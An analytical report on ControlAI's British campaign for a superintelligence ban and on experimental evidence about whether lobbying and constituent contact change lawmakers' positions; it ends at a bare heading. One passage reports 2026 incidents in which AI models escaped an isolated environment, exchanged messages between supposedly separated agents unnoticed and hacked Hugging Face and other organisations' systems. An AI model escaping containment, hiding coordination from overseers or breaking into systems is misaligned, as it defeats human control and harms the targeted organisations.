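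The draft answers the complaint that nobody can define superintelligence. It defines a superintelligence as an AI that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. This explains why people should worry more clearly than a comparison with human intelligence would, but an inspector still couldn't test a system against the definition until the system existed.

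The draft therefore also restricts what it calls precursors. Some are skills that an AI can use without meaningful human direction, such as hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing weapons. Companies would have to take precautions against improving these skills, for example by filtering training data. Another is computing power. Large suppliers would have to keep a register of who used theirs and for what. The last is automated AI research, which the bill would ban outright, with the same penalties as for superintelligence.

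These rules would affect companies long before anyone built a superintelligence. It would be a crime to develop one recklessly as well as intentionally, and the court would presume a substantial risk if a company's work had made an AI materially better at a precursor skill. The prosecution would still have to show that the company had ignored the risk, or had gone ahead when a reasonable person wouldn't have. Even so, leading models keep getting better at hacking, and AI companies use their models for more and more of their research. A law like this would force Google DeepMind, which is based in London, to change how it works or move the work abroad.

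Supporters may see this as the ban's purpose, since a ban that took effect only once superintelligence existed would be useless. But it means MPs who thought they were opposing a hypothetical machine would also be voting to restrict an existing industry.

Sobel introduced the bill under the ten minute rule on 8 September. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support it and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The MPs and peers came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the SNP, among others.

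The letter is better evidence of support than the 125 signatures on the milder statement, because it asks for a ban. It has about three quarters as many signatories as the statement had at Westminster (93), though some of them may not have signed the statement. The former ministers among them are useful because they know how to get a decision out of Whitehall, but the decision is up to current ministers, who had already said no.

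The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading for Friday 13 November. It is unclear whether MPs reached it that day, but a ten minute rule bill that the government opposes usually fails without a debate.

### What the government did

In its original statement, the campaign asked for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, and by December 2026 the government hadn't delivered that either. In a written answer of 19 January 2026, recorded by Parallel Parliament, the minister Kanishka Narayan declined to give a timetable for an AI bill. On 16 July, well after the campaign had passed 100 signatures, a peer asked about AI legislation, and the government pointed to a bill meant to make regulation better for growth, according to the Lords' record.

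In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) reported in October that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. The government was at least debating what kind of rules to have. Ministers had said in September that they were considering narrower measures on national security.

On 30 November, Burnham warned a parliamentary committee about a tipping point. He set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said he would put AI safety at the top of the G20 agenda. 10 Downing Street listed four things he wanted other countries to agree on: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks, independent experts must be able to check on them, and the public must benefit. Burnham called the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact.

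This was a big change in tone for the government, which had told the Lords in January that superintelligence was a matter of debate. But it contains no ban on superintelligence and no new British law on advanced AI. The campaign's supporters had asked the government to use the G20 presidency this way, so they got part of one request.

### Eight other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient they had found. They also recommend giving it more money. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI could comment on the draft. They disclose all this and invite criticism. Their figures are good enough to check the conclusion, although the authors had to estimate many of them.

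The number of signatories per year of parliamentary staff time is a fair measure of efficiency. ControlAI had about three parliamentary staff for 16 months, or four staff-years, so it gained about 31 signatories per staff-year. The table gives this measure for seven of the other campaigns. It leaves out Greenpeace's Climate Vote, which collected pledges from voters.

| Campaign | Lawmakers signed | Per month | Parliamentary staff-years | Per staff-year |
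|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 8 | 4 | 31 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | 4 | 5.5–11 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum | 87 | 7 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | about 50 | 1 | 1.5–6 | 8–33 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 10 | 35–70 | 6–12 |
| Conservative Environment Network, at its peak | 130 | under 1 | 45–75 | 2–3 |
| Results UK, on global poverty | 375 | under 1 | 240–320 | 1–2 |
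| Palestine Solidarity Campaign's pledge | 1,152 councillors | 576 | 0.2–0.5 | 2,300–6,900 |

ControlAI did well, but its pace falls in the middle of the range for Zero Hour, which lgonza and the co-author consider its closest equivalent, and the Big Ask gained more lawmakers per month. The pledge for councillors is not directly comparable, because councillors are far more numerous and could sign online during a war that many of them already cared about.

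ControlAI's lead shrinks further when the comparison is limited to the same kind of lawmaker. All 246 of Zero Hour's supporters sit at Westminster. ControlAI has 93 supporters there, or 23 per staff-year, which is close to the bottom of Zero Hour's range. Only about half of those 93 are MPs. Counting only MPs, ControlAI has about 12 supporters per staff-year, compared with 17 to 35 for Zero Hour and 17 to 29 for the People's Pledge. That puts ControlAI level with the top of the range for the Big Ask, which had a much larger staff.

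These ratios are sensitive to small errors. If ControlAI had averaged two parliamentary staff instead of three, its overall figure would be 47, slightly better than Zero Hour's best. Zero Hour also had more than 75,000 registered supporters, whose unpaid work doesn't count as staff time. ControlAI had other employees, 9 to 15 in all, some of whom must have helped with the parliamentary campaign.

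The campaigns' ages also affect the comparison. Results UK has been running for 40 years, and its average includes decades spent maintaining existing relationships. ControlAI's average covers only its first 16 months, when the most willing lawmakers were still available. Its pace had nearly halved by spring 2026.

ControlAI deserves credit for campaigning on a much less familiar subject. Zero Hour began after Parliament had already declared a climate emergency, and the People's Pledge began when 61% of the public wanted a referendum. ControlAI had to explain what superintelligence was before it could ask for anything. However, signing ControlAI's short statement was easier than backing a particular bill, as Zero Hour's supporters did, though lgonza and the co-author rate the two requests as equally demanding.

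ControlAI recruited lawmakers about as efficiently as some of the better British campaigns, so the evidence doesn't support the claim that it was exceptionally efficient. That is still a good result for a new group working on an unfamiliar subject without those campaigns' contacts. But it is little indication of whether the signatures will lead to a law. The Big Ask did far better in that respect, because the Climate Change Act followed within four years.

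### Would it have happened anyway?

The conversion rate excludes lawmakers who already supported the campaign, but it still counts any who were privately sympathetic. These lawmakers are more likely to accept a meeting about superintelligence.

ControlAI's signature rate doesn't show how many members it persuaded, because some who signed may already have been worried about AI. Suppose that 140 of Westminster's 1,400 members were already worried, that 55 of them accepted a meeting, and that all 55 signed. Suppose ControlAI also met 105 members who weren't worried, and 23 of them signed. It would then have 78 signatures from 160 meetings, exactly the rate it reports, but it would have persuaded only 22% of the members it met who needed persuading. These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be better or worse. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random whom to brief, but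 ControlAI approached everyone.

Finding sympathisers is still useful, because a lawmaker who worries about AI but says nothing doesn't help the cause. Many of the signatories would probably have stayed silent if nobody had asked them.

The other obvious explanation is that AI became more frightening. In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be kept apart exchanged 70,000 messages over several days without anyone noticing, and that 700 of them carried out the attack. Anthropic then found that its models had broken into three organisations' systems, and Meta reported a similar case.

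These incidents came too late to explain the first part of the campaign. ControlAI already had its 125 signatures, the Lords had held their two debates, and MPs had debated NC12. A version of the superintelligence bill was on ControlAI's website by 22 May. On 14 July, before OpenAI made its disclosure, parliamentarians were also complaining about an "AI-shaped hole" in the cyber bill, according to *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* (Howse, 2026).

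The incidents are a much better explanation for what happened from August onwards. The *Digital Explainer* cites the Hugging Face attack as a reason for Lord Tarassenko's amendments on the AI Security Institute's legal powers. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders's office gave the same incidents as the reason for his bill to ban superintelligence, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. This suggests the incidents might have led to a British bill even without ControlAI. The American case isn't a clean test, though, because ControlAI had also been sharing a draft ban with congressional offices.

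The effect of warnings from people inside the AI companies is harder to separate from that of the campaign. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on the same day that Sobel introduced his bill, and the letter to Burnham came three days later. BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI* says the letter followed warnings from experts, including an Anthropic employee, that superintelligence had a more than 10% chance of wiping out humanity. Getting 70 people to agree to a letter normally takes more than three days, so ControlAI had probably started collecting names before Coxon resigned. News of his resignation may well have made the last few names easier to get.

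Some company staff went further and endorsed a ban. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer, who thought an "existential catastrophe" was the most likely outcome of the current path. A British lawmaker who heard this from a DeepMind engineer needed a ControlAI briefing less.

Events also explain Burnham's speech better than lobbying does. He cited a letter in which the AI Security Institute said that self-improving AI had "come a lot closer in recent months" and that current safety techniques had serious limits. He had just spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The week before, a cyberattack apparently carried out with AI tools had forced the work and pensions department's services offline. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control,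 calls for global action* reports that he found it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had risen up the agenda since he took office in July. ControlAI had been briefing parliamentarians for about a year and a half by then.

ControlAI's most distinctive contribution was probably drafting legislation. Before the Hugging Face attack became public, it had written a full bill and worked with Sobel on a shutdown clause. After the summer, peers who wanted to respond to the incidents could use the existing clause, and Sobel had the bill ready while other politicians were still deciding what to propose. Free drafting help can be useful to politicians even if the briefings changed no one's mind.

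## Do briefings change lawmakers' positions in controlled experiments?

ControlAI's conversion rate, the share of briefed lawmakers who then signed, includes people who would have signed anyway. Researchers can estimate how many lawmakers a briefing persuaded by comparing those who got it with a control group of similar lawmakers who didn't.

### What a control group adds

Suppose a campaign offers a briefing to 100 lawmakers chosen at random from a list of 200. Forty accept, and 20 of them sign a statement. Two of the 60 who decline also sign. In the control group, the 100 who receive no offer, 12 sign after reading about the campaign elsewhere.

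Of the 40 lawmakers who attended a briefing, 20 signed, a conversion rate of 50%. But the campaign got 22 signatures from the 100 lawmakers it offered a briefing and 12 from the 100 it didn't, so the offers produced only ten extra signatures. This difference of 10 percentage points is the intent-to-treat effect, the average effect of being assigned to a treatment, whether or not the person received it. If the offer did nothing for the lawmakers who declined it, all ten extra signatures came from the 40 who attended. In that case, a briefing raised an attendee's chance of signing by 10/40, or 25 percentage points, and half of the 20 attendees who signed would have signed anyway.

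Random assignment gives the control group about as many already-worried lawmakers as the group offered a meeting. Comparing lawmakers who accepted with those who declined would overstate the briefing's effect, because lawmakers who are already worried are more likely to accept. In this example, that comparison would put the effect at 47 points (50% minus 3%).

A random draw can still put a few more sympathisers in one group by chance, and the standard error measures how much chance typically moves the estimate. The estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect in about 95 of 100 such experiments. If the interval includes zero, the experiment hasn't shown an effect, but it hasn't ruled one out either, because the other values in the interval also fit the data reasonably well.

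### Four experiments with real lobbyists

For *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023), Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer worked with three lobbyists in two US state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. They do not name the states, to protect their partners. One is a Southern state where lawmakers earn little, have few staff and meet for about four months a year. The other is a Northeastern state where lawmakers are well paid and meet all year.

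The first experiment, in the South, is the most like a ControlAI briefing. The lobbyist was a disabled veteran who had once interned in the legislature and still went to meetings of its Veterans Caucus. The researchers randomly assigned him 24 of the 81 members of the lower house, and he met 22 of them in their offices. For each lawmaker, they also picked four of 16 veterans' bills at random for him to cover. A caucus staffer was assigned to give the same information to another 29 lawmakers, and met 25 of them. The researchers then checked which bills each lawmaker had cosponsored. Each bill would have helped veterans but had a drawback. For example, one would have cost the state tax revenue, and business groups opposed another that encouraged employers to give veterans a paid day off.

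The other three experiments took place in the Northeast and used written messages. In 2016, a lobbyist for a private college emailed about 210 lawmakers, asking them to tweet their support for two state budget items: aid for graduate students and building grants for private colleges. Each lawmaker also received a one-page research report on one of the two items, chosen at random. Because every lawmaker was asked to support both items, the experiment tested only the added effect of the report. The lobbyist repeated the experiment in 2017, sending the report by post as well. In 2018, the president of a trade association emailed a random 96 of 196 lawmakers about student aid and sent the rest nothing.

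The table shows the intent-to-treat effects that Camp and colleagues report, adjusted for each bill's popularity. The confidence intervals are calculated from their standard errors.

| Who lobbied | Outcome | Effect, in points | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran, face to face | Cosponsoring | −1.2 | 2.1 | −5.3 to +2.9 |
| Caucus staffer, face to face | Cosponsoring | +4.0 | 3.1 | −2.1 to +10.1 |
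| College lobbyist, 2016 | Tweeting | −1.4 | 1.4 | −4.1 to +1.3 |
| College lobbyist, 2017 | Tweeting | −0.9 | 1.7 | −4.2 to +2.4 |
| Trade association president | Tweeting | 0.0 | 0.0 | See below |

### What the null results rule out

None of the outside lobbyists made lawmakers measurably more supportive. The veteran's result matters most because he met almost everyone assigned to him, so unread emails can't explain it. The upper end of his interval is +2.9 points, so he is unlikely to have won over even one lawmaker in 20 on a given bill. A conversion rate of one in three, if it were all due to persuasion, would be more than ten times that upper limit.

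The result does not rule out a small effect. Lawmakers in the control group cosponsored 16.3% of the time, so a gain of 2.9 percentage points would be an increase of nearly a fifth. A lobbyist who needed a few more cosponsors could find that worthwhile.

The email experiments are weaker evidence because hardly anyone tweeted. The 2016 percentages work out to six tweets in 210 cases without the research report and three in 210 with it. In 2017, there were seven without it and five with it, out of 206 each. The 2016 interval excludes a gain of more than 1.3 percentage points, but a gain of that size would still increase the 2.9% rate without the report by almost half.

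In the 2018 experiment, nobody in either group tweeted. The standard error is zero only because there were no tweets to measure, so it overstates the precision of the result. If the email had led 3% of lawmakers to tweet, there would have been about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no tweets from 96 people. An increase of up to about 3 percentage points is therefore hard to rule out.

Camp and colleagues also looked at whether lobbying the same lawmaker twice worked better than once, a question relevant to persistent campaigns such as ControlAI's. Support was 2.4% among lawmakers who never got the report on an item, 3.2% among those who got it in one of the two years, and 1.2% among those who got it in both. These percentages represent only two, six and one tweets respectively, too few to show much about whether persistence helps.

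Some lawmakers probably never saw the emails. But others replied, and two staffers wrote back that their lawmaker had publicised support. The researchers give several more reasons the lobbying might have failed. One is that lawmakers face so many pressures, from party leaders to the press, that no single one can have a large and consistent effect. Another is that lawmakers can infer more from a message than its sender intends. For example, a lawmaker who hears from a lobbyist late in the session might conclude that the bill is in trouble.

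### A briefing from inside the legislature

The caucus staffer seems to have done better than the veteran with the same information, but his effect is uncertain. Lawmakers cosponsored 26.7% of the bills he briefed them on, over 10 points more than the control group. However, random assignment happened to give him more than his share of two bills that were popular anyway. Adjusting for this reduces the estimated effect to 4.0 points, with an interval that includes zero.

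Camp and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the staffer's information was influential, and suggest that nonpartisan staff have more credibility than outside advocates. That suggestion fits the theory of cheap talk, but their experiment can't establish it. The two men's adjusted effects differ by 5.2 points. If the estimates are treated as independent, the difference has a standard error of about 3.7 and an interval from −2.1 to +12.5, which includes zero.

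An experiment in the same legislature a year earlier provides better evidence that staff briefings work. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) reports that briefings by the same staffer raised cosponsorship by 60% over the baseline rate. According to the dissertation containing this study, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), the staffer was assigned 76 lawmakers and briefed 74 of them in person, each on a random four of 16 veterans' bills. Lawmakers cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1% of the others. The adjusted effect is 5.0 percentage points, with an interval from 1.6 to 8.4, so this result is unlikely to be due to chance. Averaging the two years, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an effect of roughly 4.8 points, with an interval from about 2 to 8.

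The staffer was Zelizer himself. In *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), a Niskanen Center podcast interview, he says he talked his way into the legislature as a doctoral student and worked for the caucus as an unpaid intern. So the 2016 comparison is between one researcher, who wanted to know whether briefings work, and one veteran advocating for a cause. Any difference could come from their personalities or preparation rather than their jobs. Testing whether lawmakers trust staffers more than advocates would require several of each.

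These briefings took little effort, with about 15 minutes of conversation and a one-page report for each bill. Zelizer calls the effect "relatively modest", and estimates that talking to 20 lawmakers about a bill persuaded one of them to cosponsor it. He didn't ask lawmakers for anything, and told them that the caucus had endorsed none of the bills and was only providing information.

One of the 16 bills contained a serious drafting error, which the briefing pointed out. Lawmakers who heard about the error were about 16 percentage points less likely to cosponsor the bill and 17 points less likely to vote for it, even though its sponsor had fixed the error by the time of the vote. Zelizer singled out this bill only after the experiment, and the estimates are very rough because they are based on just 76 lawmakers. Still, the result suggests that lawmakers were responding to the briefing's content,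 not just doing a favour for a pleasant visitor. It is also the result most relevant to ControlAI, whose briefings are mostly warnings.

If lobbying works by changing beliefs, a briefing should work best when speaker and listener want similar things. Zelizer tested this by measuring how often each lawmaker had cosponsored other bills by the same sponsor. The briefings made little difference among lawmakers who had rarely done so. At the average level of agreement, cosponsorship rose from 5.1% to 10.7%, and the effect was larger at higher levels. The pattern becomes much less certain when he measures agreement using only the previous session, which the experiment could not have affected. If the pattern is real, a campaign should expect briefings to prompt sympathetic lawmakers to act but do little to convert opponents.

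### Dinner, phone calls and Brazilian mayors

The meeting place may matter more than the information presented. In *Social Lobbying*, Grose, Lopez and colleagues (2022) had a lobbying firm randomly divide a state's legislators into three groups. The firm asked one group to meet in the office and another to meet in a restaurant, and did not request a meeting with the third. In both kinds of meeting, the lobbyist asked the lawmaker or a staffer to support a policy on social media.

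Lobbying legislators worked at a restaurant but not in an office. In Good Authority's *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, the researchers identify the state as California and report that social lobbying produced a gain of more than 25 points over either of the other groups. Camp and colleagues cite a gain of 12 points from the same experiment. The smaller figure could cover everyone the firm invited and the larger one only those who came, but then only about half would have accepted, and the researchers describe acceptance as quite high. Either gain is large for lobbying. One of the researchers is a partner at a lobbying firm, K Street Consulting, so an independent replication would be useful.

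ControlAI can't easily apply this lesson. Its briefings are mostly office meetings, the kind that made no difference in California. The researchers point out that the public can't easily see what happens in restaurants, so moving the briefings there would be awkward for a campaign that prides itself on openness. The meals, like Zelizer's briefings, also worked least well on lawmakers whose views were far from the lobbyist's.

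Phone calls from an interest group did no better than office meetings. According to Camp and colleagues, a 2020 experiment by Yan found that a call from a group's staffer did not make state lawmakers more likely to support its legislation, but found some evidence that calls from constituents did.

The most encouraging experiment, reported in *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), involved newly elected mayors in Brazil. The researchers worked with a national association of municipalities that was holding a convention for the mayors. They randomly invited 881 mayors to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Another 937 mayors went to the convention without an invitation to the session. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to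 ask whether they were sending such letters.

Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended. Attending raised the chance that a municipality used reminder letters by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, from a base of about 32%. The standard error is 5.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 20.7 and just includes zero. Being invited raised the chance by only about 4 points, because most of the invited mayors did not attend.

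A campaign should use the smaller number to estimate what a round of invitations will achieve, and the larger one to estimate the effect of a meeting. ControlAI's conversion rate covers only the lawmakers who agreed to meet, so it doesn't measure how much its emails achieved overall, including those that went unanswered.

The session seems to have worked by changing beliefs. More than a year later, the officials' estimates of how well the letters work were about 20% closer to the figure presented in the session. This was true of tax officials as well as mayors, so the mayors must have passed the information on. In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 officials to guess the benefits of a preschool programme, then showed them the result of a real study. On average, the officials moved their estimates about a third of the way towards the study's result, though about a quarter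 of them didn't change their estimates. The officials gave more weight to larger studies.

The researchers acknowledge that reminder letters are an easy case. They are cheap and uncontroversial, and a mayor who likes the idea can order them immediately. The mayors also trusted the host organisation. By contrast, a backbench MP who comes to fear superintelligence can't ban it, and hears about it from a campaign group that wants a ban.

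### Emails about AI

One experiment has tested messages to lawmakers about AI itself. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. Some emails offered expert information with a fact sheet. Others told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of faulty facial recognition. The control group got basic background on the think tank. The emails also stressed either economic and geopolitical competition or ethics and social effects, which made six versions. Every email invited the office to a webinar.

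Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control emails, and stories raised it by 34%. The competition and ethics versions did equally well. The researchers had expected expertise to work better on such a technical subject, and they advise advocates not to underestimate stories. The result for stories supports García Martínez's habit of telling lawmakers about specific alarming experiments, and PauseAI's advice to include a personal story.

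These are relative increases, so the absolute differences may be small. If 5% of the control group engaged, for example, a 28% increase would bring that to 6.4%. Engagement means clicking a link, registering for the webinar or attending it. The control email linked to the think tank's website, while the others linked to a fact sheet or a story, which people may be more tempted to click than an organisation's home page.

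The experiment shows how to get an office's attention, which is the first step of a briefing campaign. It doesn't show whether attention leads to support, because nobody in the study took a position. A staffer might click on a story about facial recognition out of curiosity, or to find arguments against regulating it.

Schiff and Schiff's most useful finding for campaigners may be about which lawmakers engaged. Those in states that hadn't yet legislated on AI were significantly more likely to, which suggests that being new to a subject doesn't make lawmakers ignore it. Lawmakers in better-resourced legislatures were also significantly more likely to engage, perhaps because they had staff to read the emails.

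### Would these results hold for superintelligence?

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned lawmakers to briefings on extinction risk from AI. In the closest recent study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at Harvard before and after an hour-long public event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares co-wrote the book and was the speaker. The 89 people who answered both surveys raised their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment from 50.5% to 56.9%.

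Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. If lawmakers behave like this audience, briefing those who know little about AI risk could change their beliefs a good deal.

But the study has no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of being asked the same question twice, an hour apart, by people who obviously cared about the answer. Even before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A lawmaker who reluctantly agrees to a meeting is harder to persuade than someone who chooses to spend an evening at a talk about human extinction. The matched results also leave out about half of the roughly 180 people who attended.

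Briefings on superintelligence might work better than the veteran's briefings did, partly because ControlAI usually arrives before there is a bill. Camp and colleagues' lobbyists arrived after the bills were written, when lawmakers had little left to decide except whether to add their names. The researchers suggest that lobbying may matter more when lawmakers are setting the agenda or drafting. *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* supports this with records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, where lobbying didn't win committee members' votes but strongly predicted which bills moved forward. Some of that could be because lobbyists choose which bills to work on and are good at picking ones that will advance.

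Lawmakers also already know roughly what they think about veterans and colleges, while many had never considered superintelligence before ControlAI emailed them, so they have more to learn from a briefing on it. ControlAI also makes a direct request in person, which neither Zelizer nor any of the email experiments did. Some people sign things because a polite visitor asks them to, which would raise the number of signatures without changing what anyone believes.

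Other differences suggest that briefings on AI would have a smaller effect. Lawmakers almost anywhere can gain politically from backing a veterans' bill, but they may look foolish if they warn of human extinction. In the podcast, Zelizer says he expects lawmakers to influence each other much less on contested or prominent issues, because they would already be better informed. AI has become such an issue. Lawmakers who followed the news in autumn 2026 had heard the warnings from many sources, so one more briefing would probably add less than it did in early 2025.

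The evidence about superintelligence is also harder to present. A Brazilian mayor could learn that reminder letters had raised tax payments by around 12% in trials, and could give more weight to a bigger trial. Nobody can run a trial of superintelligence, so an advocate has to rely on expert opinion, experiments with much weaker systems, and argument, and the lawmaker has to decide how far to trust the advocate. If lawmakers do discount outside advocates, this would hurt ControlAI more than it hurt a veteran talking about veterans.

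ControlAI's briefings probably produce some signatures it wouldn't otherwise get, mainly because they come with a direct request on a subject where few lawmakers had a settled view. But they probably change fewer minds than the conversion rate suggests, because no office-based lobbying in these experiments had an effect nearly that large.

### A trial that a campaign could run

With some patience, ControlAI could test whether its briefings change lawmakers' positions. It can't meet everyone in a new country at once, so it has to choose whom to approach first. If it chose at random, the lawmakers lower on the list would serve as a control group until their turn came.

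The campaign would email every lawmaker in the trial the same short explanation and request to sign. It would then offer a briefing to a random half, following up as persistently as usual. After about six months, it would compare the number of signatures in the two halves. Because every lawmaker would have received the request, any difference would come from the briefing offer and the follow-up. The college lobbyist's experiments had the same structure, but used a research report instead of a briefing.

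How many lawmakers this takes depends on the size of the effect. Suppose 1% sign after the email alone. If a quarter of those offered a briefing accept, and a third of those then sign, about 9% of the group offered briefings will sign in total. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two signing rates. The 1.96 sets the usual standard of proof, a 5% risk of a false alarm if briefings do nothing, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With rates of 9% and 1%, the sum is:

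n = 7.84 × (0.0819 + 0.0099) ÷ 0.0064 ≈ 113

Rounding up to 120 per group allows for a few lawmakers leaving office. The campaign would then expect about 11 signatures in one group and 1 in the other. The formula is only approximate with such small counts, but an exact test would still have close to an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Many national parliaments are large enough for a trial of 240 lawmakers, which would require about 30 briefings. ControlAI held roughly ten a month in Britain. Detecting smaller effects would require far larger trials, as the table shows.

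| Sign after the email alone | Sign when also offered a briefing | Lawmakers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 113 |
| 5% | 13% | 197 |
| 1% | 5% | 282 |
| 1% | 3% | 765 |

The trial in the last row would need more people than sit in both Houses of Parliament combined. The email alone might do well, as in the second row, since nearly four in ten of ControlAI's British signatures came without a meeting. The same 8-point gain is harder to detect when more people would sign without a meeting.

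The biggest technical problem is that lawmakers talk to each other. Zelizer found that briefing a lawmaker had about 60% as large an effect on their officemate as on the lawmaker. This would make a briefing more valuable but harder to measure. If briefings raised signing by 8 points in the briefed group, and talk raised it by 3 points in the other group, the trial would show a gain of only 5 points. ControlAI could limit this by assigning whole offices or regional groups together, which requires a larger sample, and by not publishing signers' names until the trial ended. The drawback of waiting is that a growing public list is supposed to encourage others to sign.

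Britain is no longer a good place for the trial because ControlAI has already approached every lawmaker there. ControlAI plans to expand to the remaining G7 countries, where most lawmakers would be new to it. US state legislatures would also work, and their more than 7,300 offices could allow a trial large enough to detect a small effect.

Researchers should measure more than signatures. Official records show which lawmakers later asked a question about superintelligence, spoke about it or backed an amendment, so researchers could count these actions in both groups without contacting anyone. Someone outside the campaign should do the counting, and the researchers should publish their plan in advance so that nobody can pick the most flattering measure afterwards.

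A larger trial could also test who should give the briefing, by randomly assigning each lawmaker either a ControlAI employee or an independent scientist with the same slides. If the scientists got many more signatures, the campaign would do better to recruit scientists than to hire more advocates. If lawmakers who were offered a briefing signed no more often than those who only got the email, ControlAI could drop most of its introductory meetings and spend the time helping the supporters it already has.

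## Do voters' messages and press coverage move lawmakers?

An MP who accepts the case against superintelligence may still wonder whether any voters care. Campaigns that brief lawmakers therefore ask constituents to write to their MPs. They also seek out journalists and video makers, who can reach far more constituents than a campaign can alone. García Martínez says emails sent through ControlAI's online tool made the issue more salient to MPs once the campaign had 40 or 50 supporters.

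Constituents also get meetings more easily. *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a research digest from the US education campaign group 50CAN, describes an experiment in which 69 congressional schedulers and senior staffers filled a mock diary from a set of meeting requests. Requests from constituents did significantly better than others. ControlAI's advisers are constituents of very few lawmakers, but the people on its mailing list live all over the country.

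### Emails in New Hampshire, phone calls in Michigan

Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University ran the first experiment on constituents' messages during a campaign for smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. He worked with the American Cancer Society, as he recounts in Bridge Michigan's *Want tougher gun laws?* For the study, published in 2009, he randomly assigned 120 of the state's 424 legislators to a target group or a control group. The campaign then used its software to ask supporters to email only the targets.

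Each targeted legislator received about three emails, according to *Writing your representatives*, an Effective Altruism Forum post reviewing this research. But the emails raised support by 20 percentage points in two pivotal votes. Three emails may be a lot in New Hampshire, where each legislator represents only about 3,000 people.

The sample was small, though. If each group had 60 legislators and about half of them would have voted yes anyway, the standard error would be about 9 points and the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 2 to 38 points. The emails probably helped, but the true effect could be much smaller than 20 points.

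Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, tested the effect of voters' phone calls in an experiment covering all 148 Michigan legislators. The calls concerned a bill that would require every school district to adopt an anti-bullying policy. A consulting firm phoned voters, read them a short script about a boy who had died by suicide after older pupils assaulted him, and offered to connect them immediately to their legislator's office. The researchers aimed for 22, 33 or 65 calls per targeted legislator over two weeks, and none for the control group.

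In an experiment, state legislators assigned to receive calls from voters were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill in question. Assigning 65 calls had no more effect than assigning 22. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) suggests that state legislators hear from voters so rarely that a handful of calls may be enough.

Many of the callers may not have heard of the bill until the firm phoned them. A campaign can therefore move votes with calls it has paid to arrange, though such calls may be a poor measure of public opinion.

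These results look much better than those of the professional lobbyists whom Camp and colleagues studied. In Yan's phone experiment, too, only constituents' calls seemed to work. Constituents can vote against the legislator at the next election, which outside lobbyists usually can't do. But the comparison with Camp and colleagues is imperfect, because Bergan measured votes on a bill, which legislators have to cast one way or the other, while Camp and colleagues measured cosponsoring and tweeting, which most legislators don't do.

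Smith (2015), a former Missouri state senator, also found in *Constituent pressure may be more effective than lobbying* that contact from constituents seemed to have a substantial effect. Smith didn't run an experiment, so part of the apparent effect could come from groups mobilising voters where they already expect to win.

Bergan warns that the effect would probably be smaller on a prominent or polarising issue. The bullying bill got little press coverage, and the parties had no clear positions on it. Superintelligence was similar in early 2025, but by the autumn of 2026 it was getting heavy press coverage.

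### Showing legislators a poll

Emails and calls come from the people who care most, so they are a poor guide to what a whole district thinks. To give legislators a better guide, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in the summer of 2008, then sent a random half of the legislature the results for their own districts. These legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinions.

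It is less clear whether the information also spread to colleagues. A reanalysis by Alexander Coppock suggested that counting this spread would nearly double the effect, but he later found a coding error and concluded that the evidence was insufficient (*Information Spillovers*, 2016).

A campaign could copy this method by polling a lawmaker's constituents about superintelligence, but the poll would help only if those constituents agreed with the campaign. The New Mexico surveys also gave legislators a reason to vote no wherever voters disliked the proposals.

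### Personal messages and form emails

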